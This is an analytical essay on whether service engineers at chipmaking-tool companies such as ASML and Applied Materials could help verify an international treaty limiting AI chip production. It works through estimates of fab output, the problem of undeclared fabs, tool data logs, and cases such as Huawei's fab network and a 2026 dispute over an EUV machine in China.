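# Chip-tool service engineers as sources for verifying an AI treaty

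## What do service engineers do, and why would a treaty verifier want to hear from them?

Service engineers install, maintain, repair and upgrade the machines that make computer chips. They are employed by toolmakers, the companies that build those machines, such as ASML in the Netherlands or Applied Materials in the United States, but work inside the customer's chip factory, or fab. If states agreed to limit chips for artificial intelligence (AI), a verifier would have to check that no party was making them in secret, and service engineers are among the few outsiders who regularly see inside a fab. No treaty of this kind is in force, though drafts exist, and no service engineer today has a duty to report to an international inspector. Whether such a duty would be worth creating depends a good deal on what the job involves.

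### How a fab uses its tools, and who makes them

A fab builds a chip one patterned layer at a time. ASML's *Strategic report*, part of the company's annual report for 2025, describes the cycle. A deposition tool lays a film on the wafer, and another machine coats the film with photoresist, which reacts to light. A lithography tool projects the circuit pattern from a mask onto the resist, shrinking it on the way. Baking and developing fix the pattern, and an etch tool then removes the excess material with reactive gases. The fab may also bombard the wafer with ions to tune its electrical properties before stripping the resist and starting on the next layer. Inspection and measuring tools look for defects and for layers that do not line up. The whole process takes hundreds of steps and up to six months.

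Lithography limits how small a chip's features can be. The smallest structure a machine can print is CD = k1 × λ / NA, where λ is the wavelength of the light, NA (numerical aperture) measures how well the optics gather and focus it, and k1 covers the remaining optical and process factors. Finer patterns therefore require a shorter wavelength or better optics. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which only ASML builds, use a shorter wavelength. Immersion deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, the next most advanced kind, use 193-nanometre light and raise NA by keeping a film of water between the lens and the wafer. A fab can print still finer patterns with an immersion machine by exposing the same layer several times, but this requires extra masks and steps.

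A verifier who watched only EUV machines would miss AI chips made without them. McGuire (2025), a former White House and State Department official, testified to a subcommittee of the US Congress in *Protecting the Foundation* that the Chinese fab SMIC South runs the country's largest 7-nanometre production line. No fab in China has an EUV machine. The 7-nanometre process is some generations behind the best, but McGuire thinks China probably uses it to make AI chips.

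According to McGuire, five companies hold 80 to 85 percent of the world market for chipmaking tools: Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States, ASML in the Netherlands, and Tokyo Electron in Japan. The 2023 think-tank paper *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal*, from CSIS, breaks the market down by type of tool. American firms dominate deposition, etching and process control (inspection and measurement). Dutch and Japanese firms together had more than 99 percent of the market for the main lithography machines in 2019, and Japan also leads in the tools that handle photoresist.

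McGuire was arguing for tighter export controls, and so had reason to stress how much China depends on foreign tools, but the two accounts are broadly consistent. Chinese toolmakers do supply part of their home market. Their share was 14 percent in 2023 and is probably higher now, since their share of the world market had more than doubled since 2020. McGuire estimates that a fab with only Chinese tools could get as far as the 90-nanometre process, which first reached the market in 2004.

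A toolmaker may build its machines outside its home country. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found in 2022 that every leading toolmaker had factories abroad. Applied Materials, for example, did about half its manufacturing in Singapore.

### One tool, from delivery to scrap

An EUV machine has over 100,000 parts and, by McGuire's account, needs three Boeing 747s to ship. The toolmaker knows where it is sending each machine. A government should also know where the more advanced ones are going, since an immersion DUV machine now needs an export licence to leave the European Union, as it already did to leave the Netherlands.

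At the other end, the toolmaker's local staff take over. ASML's *Customer Support Engineer*, an advertisement for a job looking after the company's Cymer light sources, includes helping customers with receipt and installation among the duties. Engineers then run the machine until it performs as specified, an acceptance test known in the trade as qualification. The specification for the NXE:3800E, a current EUV model, includes 220 wafers an hour. The toolmaker's applications specialists also teach the customer's staff to use the machine.

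The same organisation then supports the tool through its years of use. In ASML's *Field Service Engineer* (2026), an advertisement for a job on inspection tools, the local support branch handles installation, qualification, repair and maintenance for its region, and the engineer deals with the customer daily. In the Cymer advertisement, each engineer has an assigned set of installed machines to look after. This matters to a verifier because an engineer is likely to get to know particular tools over time, and to notice when one has gone.

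Planned maintenance and repair overlap. A stopped machine can cost its owner thousands of euros a minute, according to ASML's *Customer support*, so the company tries to predict faults and fit the work into the fab's production schedule. When something breaks, an engineer may solve the problem by telephone or go to the machine. More specialised colleagues support the engineers in the fab, including more than 1,000 support staff at headquarters in Veldhoven, according to ASML's *Customer Support*, an older recruitment page. TrendForce, a market research firm, lists ASML repair centres in South Korea, Taiwan, China, the United States and the Netherlands, so sending a broken module away for repair can leave evidence outside the fab.

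Engineers also return to install upgrades. ASML sells packages that bring an older machine closer to a newer model, and in 2025 it brought NXE:3800E machines already in customers' fabs up to full specification. These upgrades can increase how many wafers a machine processes per hour, so a verifier who counted machines but ignored upgrades would underestimate what a fab could make.

A toolmaker's engineers are most likely to lose track of a machine when it is relocated. Many customers sell machines they no longer need, and ASML refurbishes some of them for new owners in new markets. But a used machine can change hands without the toolmaker present. The toolmaker may learn of the move only when the new owner asks for parts or help, and the new owner may never ask. Applied Materials competes for service work with independent firms and with customers who do their own maintenance, according to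 its *2025 annual report*. Both can keep a tool running without its maker's engineers ever seeing it.

Scrapping, by contrast, is rare. About 95 percent of the machines ASML has sold in the last 30 years are still in use. The company plans to support its PAS 5500 model, which dates from the early 1990s, until at least 2035. A state's claim to have scrapped a ten-year-old immersion machine would therefore be unusual, and the verifier would have good reason to ask who took it apart.

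Service engineers' involvement with a fab ranges from a phone call to a near-permanent presence on site. Some Cymer engineers act as site leader for a customer, and ASML describes its front-line staff as working alongside customers in their fabs. A large fab that runs around the clock with many machines from one maker probably has some of that maker's engineers on site most days. A small fab with a few old machines may see one only when something fails. The small fab is more like what a state would try to hide, which weakens the case for using service engineers as sources.

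### How many engineers there are, and where they come from

ASML has around 10,000 customer support employees, including service engineers and applications specialists, out of a workforce of more than 44,000. They look after "thousands" of installed machines, and the company sold another 535 in 2025. heise online's *Lithography systems* reported that maintenance and upgrades brought in €8.2 billion that year, a quarter of the company's sales. *Message from our CFO, Roger Dassen* attributes the growth in this income mainly to the larger number of machines in the field.

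Applied Materials earns a similar share of its revenue from its services division, which brought in $6.4 billion in the fiscal year ending in October 2025. That figure included sales of some older types of equipment, which the company now reports elsewhere in its accounts. In the last quarter of fiscal 2026, the division brought in $1.9 billion, up 17 percent from a year earlier, according to 金融界's *应用材料2026财年第四财季营收104.1亿美元、同比增53%，净利润27.2亿美元* (2026), an article on a Chinese finance portal. Subscriptions provide more than two-thirds of the revenue from recurring services and parts, which suggests standing relationships more than one-off call-outs. The company had about 36,500 regular full-time employees in October 2025, 46 percent of them in the Asia-Pacific region, and it stations its field engineers near customers' sites.

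A verifier would care about the engineers' nationality and residence as much as their number. Two states have authority over them. The host state is where the fab stands. The home state is the one whose law binds the toolmaker or the engineer, through incorporation, nationality or residence. When a Dutch engineer flies to Shanghai for a month, the host state is China and the home state is the Netherlands. When ASML hires a Chinese engineer in Shanghai, China is also the engineer's own state, and Dutch law reaches that person mostly through the employer.

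In China the second case is probably the usual one, though the evidence is indirect. The South China Morning Post reported that ASML's staff there grew from under 500 in 2017 to more than 1,500 in August 2022, but that figure is old and covers every kind of job. Liu (2026), in *ASML to Add 300 Staff in China This Year*, reported that the company was recruiting about 300 people in the country, including customer service, technical support and installation engineers. ASML has 12 customer support sites on the Chinese mainland, and says that its own engineers and its customers' engineers learn to maintain DUV machines at a centre in Shanghai. Worldwide, 28 percent of ASML's employees are not nationals of the country they work in. Given how much it recruits and trains locally, ASML is unlikely to be flying in most of its service staff in China from Veldhoven.

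ASML has more than 4,500 people in Taiwan, about a tenth of its workforce, according to Focus Taiwan (2026). Toolmakers' staff are concentrated near the fabs, as a verifier would want, but this also means they live under the authority of the governments the verifier is checking.

### The undeclared fab

Suppose a treaty caps the number of AI chips that each party may make. Each party declares its fabs, and the verifier inspects them and counts the chips they produce. Inspectors can make this count almost exact, but a party's true output also includes chips from any fab it has hidden, and inspecting the declared fabs reveals nothing about those. A treaty that counts chips therefore fails if the verifier cannot find an undeclared fab.

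Tracking chipmaking tools could help a verifier find undeclared fabs because the tools are so hard to obtain. They make up 70 to 80 percent of the capital cost of an advanced fab, by McGuire's figures, and most of them come from five companies in three countries. A verifier could in principle keep a register of every tool shipped, with its serial number, location and status. Each tool would be in a declared fab, verifiably scrapped, or missing. Enough missing tools of the right kinds would point to an undeclared fab. But the register would start from shipping records, which show only where each tool was delivered. To know where a tool is five years later, somebody has to have seen it in person.

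A milder version of the problem has already arisen with export controls. The United States lists foreign firms and sites to which sales need a licence, and McGuire gives examples of Chinese fabs missing from the list. Some belong to or work with the telecoms company Huawei, and often stand across the street from listed fabs. Others belong to SMIC, which presents them as 28-nanometre plants, though McGuire believes they are working on more advanced processes. The testimony does not give the evidence for that belief, and nobody had hidden these buildings. Still, the examples show that a fab's name is a poor guide to whom it works for or what it makes. They also show that a state could declare a fab and lie about what it makes, instead of building an undeclared one.

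A government that builds an undeclared fab probably won't call ASML when a machine breaks down, so engineers would rarely walk into a secret site by accident. But the hidden tools would then have to run without their makers' help, and McGuire thinks China could probably not keep its DUV machines going without ASML's servicing. If so, a reporting duty would do some good even if no engineer ever reported anything, because the state would have to choose between admitting engineers who might report the site and running worse machines. If the state can service the tools well enough on its own, most of that benefit disappears. How useful the engineers would be therefore depends largely on how well the state can do this, which is an empirical question.

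### Three things a treaty could ask for

Getting information from service engineers could mean a duty to report, a right to interview them, or access to the toolmaker's records. Each needs different laws and fails in a different way.

Under a duty to report, the engineer or the toolmaker must pass on certain defined facts without being asked. For example, an employer might send an engineer to install a used immersion machine at an address that is not on any list of declared fabs. If the treaty defines this as a reportable fact, the engineer must report it directly or tell the employer, who must then report it. The advantage is that the verifier doesn't need to suspect anything beforehand. But the duty works only if the engineer is willing to speak and can recognise a reportable fact, which in this case requires knowing which fabs are declared.

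An interview right gives the verifier the legal power to question a person on its own initiative. The verifier might notice that a machine has disappeared from the register and ask the engineer who last worked on it what condition it was in and whether anyone was preparing to move it. An interview can reveal information that no drafter thought to make reportable. But the verifier has to know whom to ask and be able to reach that person somewhere they can answer freely, and there may be no such place for an engineer who lives in the host state.

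A verifier with access to the toolmaker's records would not need an engineer to say anything. It would compare the company's shipping lists, service visits, parts orders and any data the tools send back with the list of declared fabs. Much of this material is held by a company in the home state, where the host state can't easily reach it. Using records also avoids the risk that the host state will pressure an engineer through relatives who live there. But the records depend on what somebody entered at the time. A service report may give the machine's serial number and the part the engineer replaced, but leave out a row of unfamiliar machines on the other side of the room.

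## What could an engineer tell a verifier about a fab?

An engineer who has just repaired a lithography machine can tell a verifier the machine's model, serial number and running hours, but probably not whose chips it was printing. The verifier needs to know which of the engineer's statements are observations and which are guesses, because a state accused of cheating will attack the guesses first.

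### What engineers see, infer and miss

The sorting below follows from the work engineers do. It does not come from a survey of them.

| | What the verifier wants to know | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Seen directly | Model and serial number of each tool serviced | An upgraded tool can do more than its model name suggests |
| | Number of tools, and of the bays they stand in | The engineer may see only part of the fab |
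| | Presence of other makers' tools | The engineer may not recognise the exact model |
| | Running hours | Hours don't show what the tool was making |
| Inferred | Process generation | The same tool can serve several generations |
| | Planned expansion | Customers change their plans and may not share them |
| | Monthly output | It depends on how often each wafer goes through the lithography machines |
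| Normally hidden | Chip designs | A repair seldom requires them |
| | Final customers | A front company can hide them even from the fab |
| | Yield, the share of chips that work | It is a trade secret |
| | What happens after the wafer leaves | Packaging and assembly usually happen elsewhere |

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) suggested that inspectors who identified a fab's lithography machines could fairly easily tell what kinds of chips it was able to make. The paper's example was EUV machines, for which this works well because chipmakers buy them for the most advanced processes. Immersion machines reveal much less. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, pointed out in *The Gaps In The New China Lithography Restrictions* that a fab can shift the same machines from one process generation to another, and that Western governments did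 not know which generation the machines already in China were running.

The formula CD = k1 × λ / NA shows how fine a pattern an immersion machine can print. In TSMC's 5-nanometre process, the finest metal lines repeat every 28 nanometres. Quadruple patterning uses extra deposition and etching to turn each printed line into four, so the machine only has to print lines 56 nanometres wide that repeat every 112 nanometres. With 193-nanometre light and an NA of 1.35, k1 is 56 × 1.35 / 193, or 0.39, which is above the physical limit of 0.25. SemiAnalysis calculated that even an older "dry" machine, which has no water under the lens, could print the lines of TSMC's 7-nanometre process at about the same k1, though at a higher cost.

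The engineer who installs an upgrade on one of ASML's NXT immersion machines knows what the customer asked for, which is a better clue to what the fab makes than the machine's model name. *The Lithography Loophole* (Fedasiuk and Torres 2026), a paper from the American Enterprise Institute, describes a December 2024 US rule that restricts software for reconfiguring DUV machines for multi-patterning. If a fab that claims to make 28-nanometre chips keeps asking for such software, its engineers have good reason to doubt the claim.

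The customer's own name for its process is weaker evidence. Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kundojjala (2024) report in *Fab Whack-A-Mole*, another SemiAnalysis article, that the Chinese memory maker CXMT renamed a 17- or 18.5-nanometre process as 19-nanometre without changing the process. The 2023 US rules took the process out of controls by changing how such processes are measured, but the new name made it look as if it had never been covered. An engineer who passed on the new name would have misled a verifier without meaning to.

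Huawei obtained wafers from TSMC through other Chinese design firms, apparently without TSMC realising. A visiting ASML engineer could not have noticed that Huawei was the final customer. The evidence came later, from finished products. Bloomberg's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025) reported that the research firm TechInsights took apart several of Huawei's Ascend 910C processors and found silicon made by TSMC. TechInsights also identified SMIC's newest process from a phone processor, according to Bloomberg's *China’s Huawei, SMIC Make Progress With Chips, Report Finds* (2025).

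Some toolmaker staff know more than a repair engineer. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi et al., 2025) claims that Applied Materials, Lam Research and Tokyo Electron taught CXMT parts of its manufacturing process. If so, a verifier with a limited number of interviews should probably ask for the toolmakers' process specialists first.

### From scanners to AI chips

Output is the inference a chip treaty would need most. The lithography machines, or scanners, give a way to estimate it:

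monthly wafers = scanners × wafers per hour × share of time in use × 720 hours ÷ exposures per wafer

An exposure is one pass of a wafer through a scanner. A die is the piece of silicon that becomes one chip. The number of working dies is the number of wafers multiplied by the number of dies on each wafer and by the yield.

An imaginary fab makes 7-nanometre AI chips on immersion scanners. The verifier estimates from satellite images and purchase records that it has between 5 and 20 scanners. ASML (2015) rated the NXT:1980Di at 275 wafers an hour, and ASML's *TWINSCAN NXT:1980Fi* gives 330 for its successor. The share of time the scanners are in use cannot be much more than 97 percent, the worldwide uptime given in ASML's *TWINSCAN NXT:1980Di*. It could be far lower, because a scanner that is ready to run may have no wafers to process. The lower limit of 50 percent used here is an assumption.

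The number of exposures is harder to estimate. According to the American Enterprise Institute paper, a 7-nanometre chip has about a dozen critical layers that an immersion scanner must expose two, three or four times each, for a total of 24 to 48 exposures if older machines handle the remaining layers. The technology news site Tom's Hardware cites a comparison with roughly 19 multi-patterning masks just up to the second metal layer, so 24 seems a reasonable minimum.

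Another assumption is that each 300-millimetre wafer holds about 80 dies. That is roughly how many fit if each die measures about 650 square millimetres, a large size, but AI dies tend to be large. The yields used here range from 20 percent, the American Enterprise Institute paper's low estimate for SMIC's 5-nanometre process, to an assumed 50 percent.

Now suppose an engineer reports that the fab has ten scanners, and that each ran for 504 of the month's 720 hours.

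| | Without the engineer | With the engineer |
|---|---|---|
| Scanners | 5 to 20 | 10 |
| Wafers per hour | 275 to 330 | 275 to 330 |
| Share of time in use | 50 to 97% | 70% |
| Exposures per wafer | 24 to 48 | 24 to 48 |
| Wafers a month | 10,300 to 192,000 | 28,900 to 69,300 |
| Working AI dies a month | 165,000 to 7.7 million | 460,000 to 2.8 million |

Knowing the scanner count and running hours narrows the range for wafers, so that the top is 2.4 times the bottom instead of nearly nineteen times. The scanner count narrows it by a factor of four and the running hours by a factor of nearly two. If the engineer also names the model, the only remaining uncertainty about wafers is in the exposures. The range for dies is still sixfold because engineers rarely know the yield.

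These figures are closer to an upper limit than to a forecast. Rated speed is a best case. eTesters' *DUV Lithography Systems*, which reproduces ASML's sales text, advertises more than 6,000 wafers in a day, an average of little more than 250 an hour. A fab may also be short of etch tools or customers. SemiAnalysis estimated that the hundred-odd DUV machines already at SMIC could support well over 100,000 wafers a month at 7 nanometres. That is about 1,000 wafers per machine, compared with 2,900 to 6,900 per scanner in the example, although SemiAnalysis seems to have counted all DUV machines, not only immersion scanners.

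To become an AI chip, a working die also needs high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacks of memory chips packaged beside it. In a 2025 article, Patel and Kourabi identified these stacks as the bottleneck in China. They expected CXMT to make about 2 million stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 Ascend 910C processors, although the available logic dies could have supplied over 5 million. Engineers in memory fabs therefore matter as sources too, because a verifier who interviewed only those in logic fabs would have overestimated China's output many times over.

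### A fab that no engineer visits

If a state fills an undeclared fab with tools bought for another site and never asks their makers for help, no engineer can describe the fab. But engineers can still report, for example, that a scanner that was in a declared fab in March was gone by September, or that a customer that used to call every month has stopped.

Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kundojjala describe how easily a buyer can divert a tool by having it delivered to a warehouse and later moving it into any fab the buyer chooses. The clue for a verifier may then be that nobody ever asked the toolmaker to install the machine.

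DUV machines in China need specialised maintenance about every six months, according to the American Enterprise Institute paper, and ASML often does it on site, so it would take about a year to notice that a customer had missed two visits. There might be an innocent explanation, such as a switch to an independent repair firm, an idle production line or a ban by the home state. US rules already forbid Americans to service tools without a licence in restricted fabs that make advanced chips. A lapsed customer therefore gives the verifier only a reason to ask to see the machine.

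Even a single scanner would be worth asking about. In the worked example, each scanner supports at least 46,000 working dies a month, so three could in principle print 1.6 million in a year. By the American Enterprise Institute paper's figures, that was Huawei's target for logic dies in 2026. The scanners would need a full set of other tools around them, so the verifier should also ask Lam Research and Tokyo Electron which tools they have lost track of.

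Verifiers have less need of engineers to find the fab itself. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify AI agreements, argues that an untracked fab would be larger and easier to detect than a hidden computing site. A Financial Times investigation, reported in heise online's *Huawei is now apparently also a chip manufacturer*, identified a Huawei fab in Shenzhen using satellite images, site visits and sources close to the manufacturers. An engineer's report of missing tools could still help a verifier decide which of many large industrial buildings to inspect.

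None of this works for a fab equipped with domestic tools. This gap is still small in lithography, where Tom's Hardware compared a reported five Chinese immersion machines with the roughly 130 that ASML deploys in a typical year. Neither Chinese company involved has confirmed the report. But foreign engineers would not notice the movements of any working domestic scanner.

### Secret production inside a declared fab

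When the cheating happens in a declared fab, engineers do visit, but most of what they see is legitimate. Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kundojjala describe two neighbouring SMIC buildings joined by an automated overhead track that can carry wafers between them. The United States restricts sales to the building that works on advanced chips. The other can import more freely because it claims to make only older kinds. An engineer working in the second building could tell a verifier that the track exists and how many scanners stand near it, but would find it harder to say which kind of chip a passing wafer will be used for.

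Running hours can expose a large understatement of output. Suppose the ten-scanner fab declares 10,000 wafers a month, and its engineers report the same 504 hours per machine. At 330 wafers an hour, the scanners would have made 1.66 million exposures, or 166 for each declared wafer. At 250 an hour, they would have made 126 for each. A 7-nanometre wafer goes through somewhat more than 80 lithography steps. Even if the fab ran all of these on immersion scanners and exposed a dozen layers four times each, a wafer would need only about 116 exposures. The state might answer that it was running test wafers, which would give the verifier a specific claim to check.

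The uncertainty would hide small diversions and changes of design. A fab that declares phone processors could print AI dies by the same process, on the same scanners, for the same number of hours. It would not need many wafers, either. Patel and Kourabi estimated in a 2025 article that SMIC could make more than a million Ascend dies with a single-digit percentage of its advanced capacity. A service engineer would be almost no help in detecting this kind of cheating, so the verifier would have to examine the masks or the finished wafers.

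### Do toolmakers understand their customers?

Toolmakers may know much less than outsiders assume. *Can You Trust Semiconductor Capital Equipment Firms?* (Patel, 2022) disputes the belief that they are the best authority on their customers' technology and building plans. In 2018 the toolmakers predicted strong growth just before chipmakers cut their spending, and shares in Applied Materials and Lam Research fell by more than 40 percent. ASML showed investors a density of 300 million transistors per square millimetre for 3-nanometre chips, while Patel expected about 200 million from TSMC. ASML's figures also implied that lithography took nearly 30 percent of spending on the main chipmaking tools, while Patel estimated 22 percent. Patel also thought Tokyo Electron underestimated how fast the cost of new logic fabs was rising.

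Most of these mistakes come from investor presentations, where a company may want to overstate the size of its market. They are little evidence of whether an engineer can count scanners. Patel was also promoting SemiAnalysis's own tracking sheet of fab projects. Still, the 2018 record is a good reason to give little weight to what toolmakers' staff believe about a customer's expansion plans.

One of the examples is more troubling for a verifier. Within three years of the introduction of 10-nanometre chips, TSMC had converted nearly all of its 10-nanometre capacity to 7-nanometre. Yet KLA claimed that the industry was then making as many 10-nanometre chips as it had made 16-nanometre chips at the same stage. KLA sells the inspection tools that such fabs depend on, so its engineers were presumably visiting them throughout, but its headquarters still lost track of which process the fabs were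 running. Perhaps nobody at KLA had asked the engineers. But a treaty party could make the same kind of switch, from a permitted process to a prohibited one, without moving any scanners.

### The 2023 report of secret Huawei fabs

In August 2023 Bloomberg reported that the Semiconductor Industry Association, a Washington trade body, had warned of a secret network of Huawei fabs meant to get round US sanctions. Business Recorder's *Huawei is building secret network for chips, trade group warns* (2023) summarised the claims: Huawei had bought at least two plants, was building three more, and was getting an estimated $30 billion from the state. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei Builds Secret Fab Network to Avoid U.S. Sanctions* named the five fabs and listed their current or planned products, mostly ordinary memory, microcontrollers and older kinds of logic chip.

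The discovery came from public sources, though it looks like the sort a treaty verifier would hope to make. In *SIA Statement on Recent News Story* (2023), the Semiconductor Industry Association denied having issued any warning. It said it had sent members a summary of market trends, drawn from public information, that mentioned some widely reported developments. It did not mention service engineers or private information from toolmakers.

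Later accusations drew on some of the same material. The chairman and ranking member of the House Select Committee on the CCP (2024) asked the US Commerce Department to act against three of the fabs: SwaySure, Pengxinxu (PST) and SiEn. Their letter cited Bloomberg's 2023 story, ownership links, reporters' visits to the sites and posts on a Chinese question-and-answer website. The South China Morning Post's *US said to weigh sanctions against Huawei’s secretive Chinese semiconductor supply network* reported that most of the companies being considered for sanctions had appeared in the association's presentation, and that it was unclear whether the department had further evidence. A verifier who counted the presentation, the letter and the press coverage as three confirmations would be counting some of the same evidence more than once.

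The toolmakers knew these fabs well. *Selling the Forges of the Future*, a 2025 report by the House Select Committee on the CCP, found that SwaySure, PST and SiEn were each among the top 30 Chinese customers of all five leading toolmakers between 2022 and 2024. In 2023 and 2024, ASML applied for US licences to send items to SwaySure, SiEn and its own repair subsidiaries in China, so it evidently expected to service machines there. Engineers could have given a verifier the fabs' addresses and counted the tools. But Huawei had tried to conceal its own role, and the engineers had no special insight into who controlled the companies.

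They might also have helped clarify what PXW, another fab in the network, was for. Tom's Hardware described it as a maker of image sensors and radio chips, but two years later the committee described it as a maker of advanced logic chips, the kind AI needs. PXW may have changed its plans, or one account may be wrong. An engineer who had seen which tools it was installing could have made a better guess than either source.

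### Checking one toolmaker against another

The committee came closest to running a trial. It spent 11 months collecting customer data from all five toolmakers, then compared their lists. Eight Chinese companies appeared in every toolmaker's top 30, and five of those eight were under US restrictions. No toolmaker could have found this overlap alone, because none could see the others' sales.

A verifier could do the same with engineers' reports, fab by fab. If Lam Research's engineers describe enough etch tools for 40,000 wafers a month, but ASML's engineers count only enough scanners for 10,000, the fab may have scanners from another maker or a room that ASML's people never enter. Or it may be using multi-patterning, which needs more etching per wafer and which the verifier would also want to know about. Engineers also walk past rival companies' machines, so someone from Tokyo Electron could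 mention a row of scanners missing from ASML's records.

When toolmakers lose contact with a fab, the timing helps a verifier judge whether the loss is suspicious. If only KLA loses contact with a customer, the customer has probably found cheaper maintenance, but if all five toolmakers lose contact within a few months, either the fab has closed or somebody has decided to keep foreigners out.

Comparing customers can also reveal when one buyer is standing in for another. Between 2023 and 2024, Lam Research's sales to Chinese companies already under US restrictions fell by about $900 million, while its sales to companies that the United States restricted only later rose by about $2 billion. The committee suspected that the second group was buying in place of the first, though it did not accuse Lam Research of breaking any law. A treaty verifier might see a similar pattern if a declared fab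 stopped ordering tools just as an unfamiliar company began buying the same ones.

Agreement between toolmakers is most useful as evidence when each has observed something separately, such as when five engineers each read a serial number off a different machine. If five engineers all heard from the same fab manager that the new building was for car chips, their reports amount to one piece of evidence, and it may be false. Sales records, like shipping records, can't show where a tool is today. The committee took the companies' data on trust, and its proposals for preventing diversion included selling only to final users and putting location tracking on the tools.

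## What do the tools' logs and remote links record?

The data that a tool sends to its maker can show that the tool is still running, and sometimes where it is, which a shipping record can't. Before relying on this data, a verifier would have to know which records leave the fab, what route they take, and who could stop or change them on the way.

### How data leaves a tool

The fab's software controls its tools through a connection that usually follows SECS/GEM, a set of standards from SEMI, the industry's trade association. The software chooses the settings for each job and starts the work, and the tool sends back events and alarms. An executive quoted in Burggraaf's *The sudden surge and interest in wafer fab e-Diagnostics* (about 2001) described the connection as a single point-to-point link, designed for running tools and gathering simple data about their state. A later standard, Equipment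 Data Acquisition (EDA), lets several programs collect more detailed data at once. Each program must first identify itself to the tool under a companion standard (SEMI, 2024), and the tool then limits what the program may do. Both connections end inside the fab, so the toolmaker receives data from them only if the customer passes it on.

Toolmakers wanted what the same executive called a "second wire" for remote diagnostics, in which the toolmaker reads a tool's data from outside the fab to find or predict faults. International SEMATECH, a research consortium of chipmakers, took up the idea in April 2000, hoping to halve the cost of supporting tools in the field. It defined "e-diagnostics" to include configuring and controlling a tool over a network, as well as monitoring it and finding its faults. KLA had installed or was installing such a link at ten of the 20 largest chipmakers. A new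 customer typically spent six to nine months auditing the link. The customer then decided which KLA employees could connect, when, for how long and to what data.

Other chipmakers were reluctant to give toolmakers remote access. Semiconductor Digest's *Who is doing what with supplier-to-fab e-diagnostics* quotes a manager at the European chipmaker ST as saying the company was "not ready to open our tools". A toolmaker's technician could sit in ST's offices instead.

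Toolmakers can reach many customers through shared private networks. PDF Solutions, which sells one called secureWISE, says in a promotional text, *Addressing Semiconductor Cybersecurity Challenges Through Industry Standards and Secure Frameworks*, that it connects more than 300 fabs and tens of thousands of tools. The fab gives the toolmaker's expert permission to open a session, and the network keeps a record of the session. Semiconductor Engineering's *Tracing The Equipment Connectivity Journey* describes how experts also use remote links to fetch log files. Toolmakers combine data from many customers to predict failures.

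If a fab allows no remote link, the engineer has to read the logs at the tool and can take away only the files the customer agrees to release. The executive in Burggraaf's article called this a Catch-22, because the toolmaker ends up sending somebody to look at the same data in person. A link reduces the need for visits. KLA was already resolving a quarter of its calls online without a visit, so a verifier who gained a data link might get fewer engineer visits.

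### What the tools log, and who can read it

The data a toolmaker receives depends on the tool, the customer and the contract. These are the kinds of records a verifier would care about most, and the people likely to hold them.

| Record | Use to a verifier | Likely holder |
|---|---|---|
| Wafers and exposures | Estimating output | The fab, and the toolmaker if the customer agrees |
| Alarms and stoppages | Telling whether the tool is in use | The fab, and the toolmaker if there is a link |
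| Part changes | Estimating use over months or years | The fab and whoever supplied the part |
| Software version | Finding upgrades that let the tool print finer patterns | The fab and the toolmaker |
| User actions | Finding out who changed what | The fab, often incompletely |
| Remote sessions | Finding out when the toolmaker last reached the tool | The fab, the toolmaker and any network operator |

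Fabs have good reason to filter this material. SEMI's *Breaking Point* lists tool data and engineering logs among a fab's most sensitive information, alongside its process recipes. Approval to share it can take several stages, according to a data-sharing company's chief executive in Semiconductor Engineering's *Zero-Trust Data Sharing Architectures Redefining Chip Manufacturing*. But a fab with a broken tool also has a reason to share. A Lam Research manager told Burggraaf that the company could give much better advice if customers also sent maps of defects and yield. A toolmaker's support files could therefore occasionally include yield, the main thing missing from an engineer's estimate of AI chip output.

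Toolmakers also withhold some data from their customers. Wang, Liu and colleagues explain in *Equipment Data is Valuable Only When it is Accessible* that SEMI's standards divide a tool's data into shareable and nonshareable kinds, and that the toolmaker and each customer agree which data belongs to each. Nonshareable data can include the toolmaker's trade secrets and readings that appear only on the tool's own screens. A verifier should ask especially about the files containing trade secrets, because a fab will find it harder to falsify a file it can't open.

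Logs of user actions are less dependable. SEMI began work on a standard for them in 2022, partly because fabs had a limited view of what individual operators did, according to its *New Proposal for Equipment Operator Access Management*. Fabs also often can't see much of what their vendors do on the tools, and many have no accurate map of where their data goes, according to SEMI's *Securing Fab Data* (2026), a summary of a conference session. Some fabs may therefore not know how much their toolmakers already collect, though a government hiding a chip programme would probably make the effort to find out.

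A SEMI standard from October 2024 has the toolmaker report the operating system, down to the build number, of each computer it connects to the factory network. These reports help a fab find insecure computers, but a verifier would want to know about the software that configures a scanner for multi-patterning. The toolmaker's upgrade records are a better source for that.

### The 2026 dispute over an EUV machine in China

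ASML keeps records of its EUV machines that are close to the tool register a treaty would need. In spring 2026, it had to use them to answer an accusation from the US government.

ASML says it can automatically detect "any interruption, abnormal behavior, or loss of connectivity" across its fleet of EUV machines. It made the claim in a document titled "No Indication of Any ASML EUV System in China", which Bloomberg saw and reported on 19 June and TechSpot later summarized. US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had told senior ASML executives in several meetings that he was concerned an EUV machine might have reached China, where the Netherlands has never allowed ASML to sell one. ASML prepared the document as a reply for Washington officials after a meeting in April. It counted 314 EUV machines in use worldwide and 26 decommissioned, with none in China. ASML added that customers could not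 move a machine without its help because of the special handling required.

An EUV machine weighs about 180 tonnes and needs constant servicing, so ASML also thought it close to impossible for anyone to move one unnoticed (Gore-Langton, 2026, *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China*). Some weeks before the story broke, its chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, had said that every machine was either in use with a customer whom ASML monitored or back with the company in pieces (Loizos, 2026, *The US says ASML’s top chip tool may be in China*).

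Several American officials, speaking anonymously, told Bloomberg that ASML had shipped components and special transport equipment for EUV machines to Chinese customers. They did not publish their evidence and refused to show any records, citing the records' sensitivity. They also did not say they had proof of a complete machine in China. ASML denied both claims. It asked repeatedly for the evidence but got none, according to The Economist's *Has China obtained the world's most important machine?*. Some people briefed on the claim called it "unverified" yet "not unfounded".

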